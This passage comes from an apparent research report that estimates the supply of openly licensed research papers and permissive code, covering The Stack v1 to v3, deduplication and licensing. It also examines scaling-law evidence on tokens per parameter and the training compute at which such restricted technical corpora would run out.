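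If the remaining papers are of average length, peS2o shrinks from 45.7 billion tokens to between 18 and 28 billion. PubMed Central is biomedical, so a cautious developer would drop it entirely. What remains of peS2o, together with arXiv, comes to between 23 and 33 billion tokens, down from 88 billion tokens of papers in the Common Pile. Adding the 165 billion tokens of patents gives a corpus of nearly 200 billion, about 85% of it patents. A corpus of only mathematics would be smaller still, since just 136,000 of the peS2o papers, or about 1 billion tokens, are in mathematics.

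Applying the same range to the blog's 1.1 trillion tokens leaves 0.4 to 0.7 trillion for all the natural sciences, engineering, computing and mathematics. This estimate may be too low, because medical research is probably overrepresented among openly licensed papers, as its funders often require open access. If so, excluding medicine would remove a smaller share of the whole literature than of the openly licensed papers.

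Sorting by field is also a crude way to remove information about people. Biology, which the estimate keeps, accounts for up to a quarter of the papers and includes work on human brains and behavior. Computer science includes research on persuasion, recommendation systems and language models. Sorting by field also leaves in authors' names. The privacy filter for Olmo 3's PDFs removed documents that revealed personal details, but deliberately kept research articles that give their authors' names and employers. A developer who wanted to remove more of this information would have to filter paper by paper, and would end up with less text than these figures suggest.

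### The counts side by side

The rows below overlap, and their tokenizers differ. Dates are those of the newest documents where known, and otherwise of the collection or estimate.

| Source | Unique tokens | License status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research papers (estimate) | 1.1 trillion | Mostly paywalled | 2024 |
| Olmo 3 academic PDFs | 972 billion | Free to read, rights mixed | December 2024 |
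| FinePDFs, all subjects | Over 3 trillion | Free to read, rights mixed | 2025 |
| Common Corpus, scientific part | 281 billion | Open, but some records disputed | 2025 |
| SciLaD | 68.7 billion | Free to read, 54% with no identified license | June 2023 |
| Common Pile, peS2o | 45.7 billion | Open | October 2024 |
| Common Pile, PubMed Central | 36.8 billion | Open | Late 2024 |
| Common Pile, arXiv papers and abstracts | 5.5 billion | Open | Late 2024 |
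| Olmo 3, arXiv | 21.4 billion | Free to read, rights mixed | April 2023 |
| FineMath 3+ | 34.1 billion | Web pages, rights mixed | September 2024 |
| OpenWebMath | About 13 billion | Web pages, rights mixed | 2023 |
| Common Pile, Stack Exchange (forum) | 22.4 billion | Open | December 2024 |
| Common Pile, US patents | 165 billion | Public domain | Late 2024 |
| Common Pile, open textbooks and academic books | 4 billion | Open | Late 2024 |
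| Books in shadow libraries, all subjects (estimate) | Just under 4 trillion | Mostly in copyright | 2024 |
| All books, all subjects (estimate) | 21 trillion | Mostly in copyright | 2024 |

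## How many tokens of permissively licensed code exist

Code is the largest part of a restricted corpus. The public code on GitHub comes to about 5 trillion tokens after cleaning, several times the likely total for research papers. But most of it has no license, and probably less than a trillion tokens have a permissive one, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which lets anyone reuse the code with few conditions.

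### From 92 terabytes to 3

Most open counts of code go back to The Stack, a series of datasets started by BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, built the first version in four steps:

1. They took 221 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity and managed to download 137 million of the repositories (project folders).
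2. They dropped binary files and most files over 1 MB, and stored each distinct file once. Only about a tenth of the 51.8 billion files were distinct, and these took up 92.4 TB.
3. They ran a license detector and kept the permissively licensed files. For 30 popular languages, this cut 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB.
4. They removed near-duplicates, which left 1.45 TB.

The license filter removed the most. The detector found no license in 82% of repositories, while MIT and Apache 2.0 together covered 12%.

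The fourth step is needed because programmers often copy a file and change a few lines, which makes it a distinct file with almost nothing new in it. Kocetkov and colleagues treated each file as a set of words and measured the overlap between two files by their Jaccard similarity, the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

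Comparing every pair of files would take too long, so the program uses a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each word in a file into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two files have the same smallest number equals $J$. Repeating this with 256 hash functions gives each file a short signature, and the share of matching entries in two signatures estimates $J$. An index then finds files with similar signatures, and the program removes some files from each group whose members overlap by more than 0.85. This removed 39% of the permissively licensed files and 54% of their volume.

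A test on Python code suggests that near-duplicate files are not worth counting. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models for the same number of steps on different versions of the data. Given 100 attempts at each of 164 programming problems, a model trained on permissively licensed code solved 27% of them, and one trained on the same code without near-duplicates solved 37%. A model trained on near-deduplicated code under all licenses solved 44%, so the license filter removed useful code.

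The 3 TB usually cited for The Stack can refer to two different amounts of code. The first release had 3.1 TB of permissively licensed code in 30 languages before near-duplicates were removed. BigCode then expanded the dataset to 358 languages and accepted more licenses, which raised the permissive total to 6.4 TB. Removing near-duplicates reduced that to 3 TB, according to BigCode's *the stack dedup*. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) confuses the two, giving the first release's 3.1 TB as the deduplicated size of the 358-language version.

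### Most of The Stack v2 has no license

In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) built the second version of The Stack from a September 2023 copy of Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code. Removing near-duplicates cut the data from 67.5 TB to 32.1 TB. They then removed machine-generated files, data files and web pages with little visible text, and capped some of the largest languages. HTML fell from 2.4 TB to 0.1 TB. This left 775 billion tokens of code.

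People often quote about 900 billion tokens instead. This figure refers to the 913 billion tokens that Lozhkov and colleagues used to train StarCoder2-15B, their largest model. They went through this dataset between four and five times. It includes 138 billion tokens from other sources, such as arXiv papers, Wikipedia and programmers' discussions.

Much of the increase over the first version came from a change in the license rule. The Stack v1 kept only permissive code, whereas v2 also keeps files with no detected license. It still leaves out copyleft code, which people may reuse if they share modified versions on the same terms. This is legally strange, because a copyleft license grants conditional permission, while a file without a license grants none. The newsletter article *Fresh Data for Coding Models* makes this point about the third version, which follows the same rule.

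For v2, Lozhkov and colleagues found no license in GitHub's activity records for 96.93% of repositories. This is not the share that is unlicensed, because they then searched the files in those repositories for license texts and applied any license they found to all files in the same folder and its subfolders.

The Common Pile gives a better estimate. Kandpal and colleagues used the same license detection to keep only the openly licensed part of The Stack v2, which left 4.8 TB of code. That is 15% of v2 if they started from the deduplicated version and 7% if they started from the full one. The deduplicated version seems more likely, because v1 held 6.4 TB of permissive code before near-duplicate removal, and the full v2 should hold more than that. So roughly 85% of v2 by size has no detected license.

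Even the permissive part may include restrictively licensed code that someone copied into a permissively licensed repository (license laundering), because in v1 Kocetkov and colleagues accepted a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive license.

### Five trillion tokens in 2025

Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, is much larger. Its crawl, which ended in August 2025, downloaded 224 million repositories directly from GitHub.

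| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest code | 2022 | September 2023 | August 2025 |
| Licenses | Permissive | Permissive or none detected | Permissive or none detected |
| Before near-duplicate removal | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After near-duplicate removal | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training tokens, code only | About 200 billion | 775 billion | About 4.9 trillion |

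The v3 training set is over six times the size of v2's, though the raw collection grew by only 68%. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, this is partly because a software bug made v2's near-duplicate removal discard more files than intended. It removed 52% of the volume, compared with 13% in v3. Much of the "new" code in v3 therefore already existed in 2023, and estimates of public code that rely on v2, including Educating Silicon's 0.78 trillion tokens, are far too low.

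If 15% of v3's training set is permissive, as in v2, it has about 0.7 trillion tokens of permissive code, and if 7% is, it has about 0.35 trillion. The figure could also be higher than either, since permissively licensed projects may pass quality filters more often than unlicensed code such as abandoned homework. A developer could separate the two groups, because v3 labels every file as permissive or unlicensed.

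Other corpora are smaller. Langlais and colleagues selected permissively licensed files from The Stack v1 and v2, applied quality filters and were left with 283 billion tokens. This is the most direct count of clean permissive code, though it predates v3 and the bug fix.

Selecting by popularity cuts the stock even more than selecting by license. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) crawled GitHub but took only repositories with at least ten stars, and got about 187 billion tokens. That is under 4% of v3's training set, so most public code is probably in repositories with fewer than ten stars. These counts don't measure how much a model can learn from such code. They also depend heavily on filtering. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found over 1.5 trillion tokens in The Stack v1, of which only about 200 billion went into a training set.

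### Copyleft, old versions and private code

A developer who wants more licensed code could admit copyleft projects. In Kocetkov and colleagues' list of the most common licenses, copyleft ones cover about 2.6% of repositories and permissive ones about 14%. Copyleft code would then add about a fifth to the permissive stock, assuming that projects of both kinds are about the same size. The share may be rising. RedMonk's *open source licensing 2026* (2026), by a firm of software industry analysts, reports that permissive licenses fell from 82% of licenses in GitHub data in 2022 to 73% in 2025. If all the rest were copyleft, it would add a little over a third. (RedMonk warns that small samples may explain the drop, and data from package registries show no similar shift.)

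Project histories are another possible source, because GitHub keeps every past version of a file and The Stack contains only the latest. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) measured how much the older versions would add, using a random sample of 306 active, permissively licensed repositories. The median history held the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code, but only about two copies' worth of text remained after near-duplicate removal, because about nine in ten of a file's tokens stay the same when someone edits it. History might therefore double the amount of code from an active project, and would add less for the many repositories that their owners uploaded once and never changed.

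Only rough guesses exist for the amount of private code. Educating Silicon reports estimates of 1 to 3 trillion lines for all the code ever written, or 10 to 30 trillion tokens at about 10 tokens a line. Most of this code is private, and some is lost. The blog considered the total plausible because it was about 20 times its figure for public code. That argument no longer works, because a single cleaned public dataset now has 4.9 trillion tokens.

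The training set of v3 averages about 3.2 bytes per token, so the full 113.7 TB raw collection would be about 35 trillion tokens, which is more than the estimate for all the code people have ever written. The estimate may be too low, or it could still be right if most of the raw collection is material that nobody typed, such as data files and machine-generated code. In either case, private code is of little use to most developers, though a large software company could add its own.

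### Taking out the conversation

Code corpora often include a lot of human conversation, which would have to be removed to keep a system from learning about people. Discussion outside the code is the easiest part to remove. StarCoder2's training data includes 19.5 billion tokens of pull requests (proposed changes, with reviewers' comments), 11.1 billion of issue threads, where users report bugs and argue about features, and 10.3 billion from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Dropping all three would remove 41 billion tokens, or 4.5% of the dataset's 913 billion. The Stack v3 has none of this material. It also has no commit messages, the notes programmers attach to each change, because its makers didn't collect project histories.

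The repositories themselves contain far more human language. Markdown, which programmers use mostly for documentation, makes up 13% by size of v2's training data in 32 popular languages, and HTML, the format of web pages, makes up another 5%. Comments are harder to separate, but in a sample of 10,000 Python files, Kocetkov and colleagues found that comments and docstrings (descriptions of what a piece of code does) made up 18% of the volume.

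As a rough estimate based on these shares, removing Markdown and HTML would reduce v2 from 775 billion tokens to about 640 billion. If other languages have the same share of comments as Python, removing comments too would leave about 520 billion, a third less than the original total. The same proportional cut would reduce v3 from 4.9 to about 3.3 trillion tokens, and its permissively licensed part from about 0.7 to 0.5 trillion.

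Even then, the variable names and error messages would remain. Stripping the comments also removes more than tokens, because comments are where programmers explain what the code is for. Kocetkov and colleagues call this text essential for teaching a model to write code from a description. When Kandpal and colleagues prepared the Common Pile's code for training, they did the opposite of what a strict developer would do and used classifiers to keep only educational and well-documented files.

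### Growth since 2022

The first version's 6.4 TB can't be compared directly with v2's 67.5 TB and v3's 113.7 TB, because it counts only permissive code. The crawl behind it had already found 92.4 TB under all licenses. Comparing v2 with v3 is fairer, since both follow the same license rule, and shows growth of 68% in 23 months, or 31% a year. That rate may be too high, because v3 was built from two combined lists of repositories and probably includes old code that v2 missed. The number of repositories rose from 137 million in mid-2022 to 224 million in August 2025, or about 17% a year. That rate may be too low, because v3 leaves out unpopular forks (copies of other people's projects).

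At those rates, public code doubles every two and a half to four and a half years. It grows much faster than the research literature, but far more slowly than the demand for tokens to train frontier models.

AI systems wrote an unknown share of the new code. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* describes the AI-written part of a 2025 crawl as substantial but gives no percentage. Some repositories record which assistant their owners used, and for others researchers would have to infer it. Coding assistants learned from general text, so the code they write, and especially the comments and documentation, could pass on some of what a restricted corpus is meant to exclude. It is unclear how much information about people would get through this way, and for plain program code it may be very little.

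A strict developer could avoid the problem by using only older code. Hugging Face includes a modification date for each file in v3, though it warns that these dates are only as accurate as GitHub's records. If v2 and v3 covered GitHub equally well, about 40% of v3's raw volume would date from after September 2023. The cutoff might have to be earlier than that, since Lozhkov and colleagues note that GitHub's assistant, Copilot, had over 1.3 million paying subscribers by January 2024. With a fixed cutoff, the developer would not benefit from later growth in public code.

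## How many tokens per parameter code, mathematics and science need

Whether a few trillion tokens of code and technical prose are enough depends on how many tokens a model of a given size can use well. The usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from general text. One team tested it on code and found that 150 worked better, but other experiments on code suggest much lower figures. There is less evidence on mathematics and almost none on scientific prose.

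### Where the best ratio comes from

In the Chinchilla law, the avoidable part of the loss is a penalty for limited size, $A/N^{\alpha}$, plus a penalty for limited data, $B/D^{\beta}$. With a fixed compute budget $C = 6ND$, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The size penalty then falls by about $\alpha$ percent and the data penalty rises by about $\beta$ percent. At the best split, these two changes cancel out:

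$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Replacing $D$ with $C/6N$ and solving for $N$ gives the optimum that Hoffmann and colleagues published:

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Dividing $D$ by $N$ gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

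$$\frac{D}{N} = \frac{1}{G^2}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the exponent is zero and the best ratio is the same at every scale. If $\alpha$ is larger, the size penalty shrinks faster than the data penalty as training grows, so more of the extra compute should go to data and the ratio rises. If $\beta$ is larger, the ratio falls. A large data exponent means that the data penalty shrinks quickly, though it is easy to misread as a sign that a model needs a lot of data.

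When the exponents are equal, the ratio reduces to $(B/A)^{1/\alpha}$. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with exponents of about 0.35, the ratio is the familiar 20 tokens per parameter if $B$ is 2.85 times $A$. Because $1/\alpha$ is nearly 3, a 10% error in $B/A$ changes the best ratio by about 30%.

Missing the best ratio costs surprisingly little, however. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) describes such a miss by dividing the model's size by $\sqrt{m}$ and multiplying its tokens by $\sqrt{m}$, which leaves compute unchanged and makes the ratio $m$ times the optimum. With equal exponents, this multiplies the avoidable loss by

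$$\frac{1}{2}\left(m^{\alpha/2} + m^{-\alpha/2}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 0.35$, a tokens-per-parameter ratio ten times too high or too low adds about 8% to the avoidable loss. For Chinchilla, this increase would be less than 1% of the total loss.

### A direct test on code

Luo and colleagues trained 117 models on public GitHub code, combining nine model sizes with thirteen amounts of data. They report ranges of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens, though the largest model in their list of runs has 3.18 billion parameters. They measured loss on 6.3 million tokens of production code from a private codebase, which reduces the risk that the models had already seen it. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the results and got $E = 0.2193$ for the loss floor, $A = 534.374$ and $\alpha = 0.4853$ for model size, and $B = 76.0743$ and $\beta = 0.2983$ for data.

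Since the size exponent is much larger than the data exponent, the best ratio of tokens to parameters should rise with compute, by a factor of about 1.7 for every tenfold increase. With these constants, the best ratio at a budget of $5.36 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP is about 200 tokens per parameter. The team also fitted a more flexible formula, the Farseer law, in which the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. This formula gave a best ratio of 150.

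They then trained three more models at that budget:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The model trained on 150 tokens per parameter had the lowest loss, so the rule of 20 is too low for code. But the model trained on 20 had a loss only 1.2% higher, even though it used 63% less code and its ratio was less than a seventh of the predicted optimum. For a developer with a limited corpus, this small difference may matter more than the best ratio, because code models lose little when they are trained on less data.

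The 1.2% somewhat understates the disadvantage of training at 20 tokens per parameter, because part of the loss may be unavoidable. If the floor of 0.2193 is right, the avoidable loss was about 9% higher at 20 tokens per parameter than at 150. By the same fitted law, a model at the best ratio could match the 20-token model with a little under two thirds of the compute. But the floor is doubtful. The Farseer law, whose floor is practically zero, predicted the three losses to within about 1%, while the Chinchilla form overestimated them by 1.7% to 3.5%.

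Three models are also too few to locate the optimum precisely. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated theirs by fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, plotted against the logarithm of model size. The same method applied to these three models gives a minimum at about 80 tokens per parameter. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that the true optimum could be well below 150. The Farseer law's errors suggest the same, because the model at 20 tokens per parameter did better than the law predicted and the model at 424 did worse.

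### Adding general text or other languages

To measure how much general text helps when code is scarce, Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 experiments twice, with code making up 70% of the data in one set and 30% in the other. They compared models by the number of code tokens alone, so the mixed models had general text on top of the same amount of code. At 0.94 billion parameters, the mixed models still did worse than pure-code models at every ratio.

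The fitted curves predict that general text helps smaller models. At 31.6 million parameters, the 70% mixture is better than pure code until the model has nearly 300 code tokens per parameter. However, the smallest model in the experiments had about 200 million parameters, so this prediction is well outside the tested range. The evidence that general text harms larger models is stronger and more relevant to an advanced system.

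Other programming languages may be a better supplement. *Every Programming Language Matters* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained twice on 64 billion tokens of one language with models trained once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of another language. Six of the seven languages consistently benefited from the second language. Java gained the most, with C# cutting its loss from 0.903 to 0.718. Python usually did slightly worse when another language was added.

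### Evidence that code needs fewer tokens

By contrast, Hoffmann and colleagues' own experiment on GitHub code found that the best number of tokens grows with compute as $C^{0.47}$ and the best number of parameters as $C^{0.53}$, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls by about 13% for every tenfold increase in compute. Luo and colleagues' constants imply that tokens should grow as $C^{0.62}$, which would make the ratio rise. Hoffmann and colleagues took their result as a sign that scaling does not depend on the dataset, but they used only four compute budgets for it.

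In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) expects code to need less data per parameter than English because it compresses much better. He trained models on artificial languages generated from random grammars of varying complexity. He measured that complexity with gzip, a file-compression program, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller file. As the text became harder to compress, the best split of compute between parameters and data moved toward more data. He estimates that a model with a better split could have matched StarCoder, an earlier code model, with 24% fewer FLOP.

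Pandey argues that because code is repetitive, a model learns it quickly and then gains little from more. Luo and colleagues argue that the same repetition means a model that has learned the common patterns must train on a great deal of code to learn anything new. Both could be true at different stages of training. Pandey's largest dataset had 100 million tokens and his smallest model had about 4 million parameters, so none of his runs went beyond about 24 tokens per parameter. His experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether 150 tokens per parameter is better than 20, and he acknowledges that he did not show that his result holds for real datasets.

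Yang, Guo and colleagues also trained 420 models, each on a single programming language, with up to 3.1 billion parameters and 64 billion tokens. They report that adding data helps more than adding parameters in every language. If they mean that the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, the derivation above implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls with compute, even though their finding seems to support a high ratio. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues are wrong to say that languages with a relatively high data exponent, such as Python, favor larger datasets. The exponents in their experiments were largest for Python and notably smaller for Rust, so a single ratio for "code" is an average over the languages in the corpus.

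The cleanest comparison between subjects comes from Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They trained 88 models on each of six corpora, including StarCoder's code, mathematics from ProofPile 2 and general web text from FineWeb. The architecture, tokenizer and training settings were the same throughout, so only the text differed. They fitted both the Chinchilla law and a formula of their own, which combines the two penalties differently. Their published constants imply these ratios at $10^{21}$ FLOP:

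| Corpus | Tokens per parameter, Chinchilla law | Tokens per parameter, their formula |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder (code) | About 32 | About 14 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | About 33 | About 14 |
| FineWeb (general web text) | About 15 | About 10 |

By the Chinchilla law, code needs twice as many tokens per parameter as web text, but by the other formula it needs only about 40% more. Rounding the constants to two or three digits could by itself shift the figures in the first column by half, and the budget is twenty times the largest one used in the fits. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the best model size is roughly the same for all six corpora. Luo and colleagues' law gives about 130 tokens per parameter for code at this budget, four times the higher of these two estimates.

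### Why the estimates for code differ

Tokenizers explain a little of the gap. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a rule of about 60 bytes per parameter. If code follows that rule, it needs about 19 tokens per parameter at the 3.2 bytes per token of The Stack v3, compared with about 13 for English. That increase of about 40% is far too small to explain the gap between 20 and 150.

The choice of test data can matter more. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, 2025) trained models at nine compute budgets and found the best model size separately for code and for questions that test factual knowledge. At the smallest budget, switching the text used to measure loss changed the best model size by more than 30%, and by almost 50% with some training mixtures. With compute fixed, the ratio of tokens to parameters falls with the square of model size, so a 50% difference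 in size changes the ratio more than twofold. The effect was smaller at larger budgets, but the best size still varied by over 10% at the three largest. Luo and colleagues tested their models on a company's production code, which may favor a different ratio than typical GitHub code would.

When code made up 20% of the training data, Roberts and colleagues found that code tasks did best with smaller models and more tokens than the overall optimum, which agrees with Luo and colleagues. But as they raised the share of code to over 80%, the optimum for code moved toward larger models. Part of the apparent need for data may therefore come from having too little code in the mixture, in which case a pure code corpus would need fewer tokens per parameter than the 20% result suggests. They varied the mixture only at $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute in Luo and colleagues'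 test.

A poor choice of training runs can also produce a misleading ratio. If every model in a study trains at 20 tokens per parameter, size and data always rise together, and no formula can reliably separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) derives a test for whether a study covers enough different ratios. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed, most of them narrowly. In the paper's own experiments on small models, designs that varied the ratio freely predicted new results better in 97.3% of comparisons.

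This problem probably did not distort the code estimate. Luo and colleagues' runs cover ratios from about 0.6 to over 600, and the test's formula gives them a score about three times the passing mark. Their three extra runs also compare trained models directly, without relying on a fitted curve. I would therefore give those three runs the most weight, and they suggest about 100 tokens per parameter for code at around $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, though values of 30 or 200 are still possible.

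### Mathematics and science

The ProofPile 2 runs are the best evidence available for mathematics. They indicate that mathematics needs about as many tokens per parameter as code, roughly 33 or 14 depending on the formula. Under the Chinchilla fit, the ratio also rises by about 20% for each tenfold increase in compute. ProofPile 2 mixes papers, web pages and mathematical code, so the result may not hold for a corpus of papers alone, and it is not evidence about formal proofs.

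Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in for reasoning in general and did not test mathematics. They acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. Their results on factual knowledge may be a better guide to the sciences. Larger models trained on fewer tokens did better on knowledge questions, even when knowledge and code made up equal shares of the training data. Roberts and colleagues suggest this is because facts are hard to compress. A model can work out many lines of code from a few rules, but it has to store the melting point of each compound separately. If so, fact-heavy fields such as chemistry and biology would need fewer tokens per parameter than code, which would help a developer with few papers to train on. However, their knowledge tests were mostly general trivia and exam questions, so this is a guess about scientific text.

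*Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) fits a scaling law to a different kind of scientific data, molecules written as strings of characters. The best ratio of tokens to parameters fell steadily as compute rose, for every way of writing the molecules that it tested. But the compute budgets ran only from about $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP, and these strings have little in common with the text of a chemistry paper.

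### Extrapolating to large models

All of these experiments are small next to a frontier training run, and small differences in the exponents grow large over such distances. If the best number of tokens grows as $C^b$, the ratio of tokens to parameters grows as $C^{2b-1}$. In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Nesov collected estimates of $b$ from several developers, including Meta's Llama 3 team, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the American company Imbue. The table adds the estimates for code and mathematics:

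| Study | Training text | $b$ | Change in best ratio per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | General | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0 to +20% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Code | 0.47 | −13% |
| DeepSeek | General | 0.47 | −13% |
| Llama 3 | General | 0.53 | +15% |
| Imbue | General | 0.59 | +51% |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.54 | +22% |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | Code | 0.56 | +29% |
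| Luo and colleagues | Code | 0.62 | +73% |

Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the fit behind the 0.54 in the first row, and their constants give 0.49. The remaining estimates still disagree. Nesov extrapolates them to about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, and gets 12 tokens per parameter from DeepSeek's exponent, 41 from Llama 3's and 154 from Imbue's. He concludes that the best ratio at large scale could be anywhere from 20 to 200. Some experiments show no trend. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a steady 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on web text, whichever method selected the pages.

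Luo and colleagues' law would give about 1,700 tokens per parameter at the same scale. I see no good reason to plan around that number, because the scale is nearly four orders of magnitude beyond their largest test and they warn that the constants depend on their setup.

For a fixed compute budget, going from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter takes only about three times as many tokens. Choosing the wrong ratio probably also raises loss less at larger scale. Nesov points out that the curves of loss against model size seem to flatten at higher compute. This would be expected if a given error in the ratio increased the avoidable loss by a fixed percentage, since larger training runs have less avoidable loss left.

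### Why developers train past the optimum

Developers often use far more data than any of these estimates recommend. Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, is a useful example because its three sizes trained on similar amounts of text:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | About 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B | About 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3 405B | About 15.6 trillion | About 39 |

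*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) puts the compute-optimal amount for the 8B model at about 200 billion tokens, so Meta used 75 times as much. The 405B model was close to the 41 tokens per parameter that Meta predicted from its scaling experiments. High ratios in published models therefore mostly reflect a choice to make the model small, and so cheap to run, rather than a need for that much data.

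Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Running it has therefore used as much compute as training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A popular model can process far more tokens than that, so using more compute in training to get a smaller model of the same quality can reduce total compute.

Among Luo and colleagues' three test models, the one trained on 424 tokens per parameter had a loss only 0.7% higher than the one trained on 20, and it takes about a fifth as much compute to run. A developer with a restricted corpus can instead train a larger model on fewer tokens. Going from 150 tokens per parameter to 20 cut the code required from 341 billion tokens to 127 billion, but the loss was slightly higher and the model takes 2.8 times as much compute to run.

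## At what training scale the restricted corpora run out

A corpus runs out when a compute-optimal training run would use every token in it once and still need more. About 2 trillion tokens of code and research papers run out at roughly $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a scale that developers of general models had passed by March 2023. Including all public code and training on the data four times raises the limit more than a hundredfold, but the largest known training runs have passed that too.

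### Turning tokens into compute

One compute-optimal pass over $D$ tokens takes $0.3D^2$ FLOP at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At 150 tokens per parameter, the ratio that did best in Luo and colleagues' test on code, it takes $0.04D^2$ FLOP.

The table applies both ratios to several versions of the corpus. The 0.9 trillion figure is the size of StarCoder2's training set, which people usually quote for code, though some of the set is not code. Adding the 1.1 trillion tokens estimated for all research papers gives 2 trillion, and replacing StarCoder2's data with all 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3 gives 6 trillion. The last two rows count each of four passes over the data as new text, which somewhat overstates the value of repeats. The last column names a model whose training compute exceeded the limit at 20 tokens per parameter.

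| Corpus | Tokens processed | Limit at 20 tokens per parameter (FLOP) | Limit at 150 (FLOP) | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed papers | 0.09 trillion | $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ | GPT-3 (2020) |
| Permissively licensed code | 0.7 trillion | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ | GPT-3 (2020) |
| StarCoder2's training set | 0.9 trillion | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ | GPT-3 (2020) |
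| That set and all papers | 2 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ | GPT-4 (2023) |
| All public code and all papers | 6 trillion | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ | GPT-4 (2023) |
| StarCoder2's set and all papers, four passes | 8 trillion | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
| All public code and all papers, four passes | 24 trillion | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | Grok-3 (2025) |

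The limits are lower at 150 tokens per parameter because the number of tokens is fixed, so a higher ratio means a smaller model. For example, 0.9 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 45 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, but only 6 billion at 150. A smaller model takes less compute per token, so the corpus runs out at a smaller training scale.

The lower limit assumes 150 tokens per parameter, but code models lose little performance at 20. A developer can therefore go well past that limit before the shortage of data does much harm.

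### Training past the limit

A developer can also go past the limit for 20 tokens per parameter by making the model larger while the data stays the same. The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of how much this helps. At the compute-optimal balance, the penalties for limited size and limited data are about equal. Multiplying the parameters by $k$ shrinks the first penalty by $k^{\alpha}$ and leaves the second unchanged. If both exponents equal $\alpha$, the larger model does as well as a compute-optimal run with $m$ times the original compute and as much fresh data as it needs, where

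$$m = \left(\frac{2}{1 + k^{-\alpha}}\right)^{2/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.35$, using ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same data gives the same improvement as 6.4 times the compute would with unlimited data. A hundred times the compute is equivalent to about 19 times, and even an infinitely large model is equivalent to only about 50 times. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put this limit at up to two orders of magnitude, using the original Chinchilla constants.

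For the 2-trillion-token corpus, a hundredfold increase means a model with 10 trillion parameters and a training run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The model would perform about as well as one trained compute-optimally on unlimited technical text with about $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is roughly the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. This would be a poor use of money, because such a large model would be expensive to run as well as to train. The estimate is uncertain, because the Chinchilla law is least accurate when model size and data are far out of balance.

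### How the limits compare with frontier training

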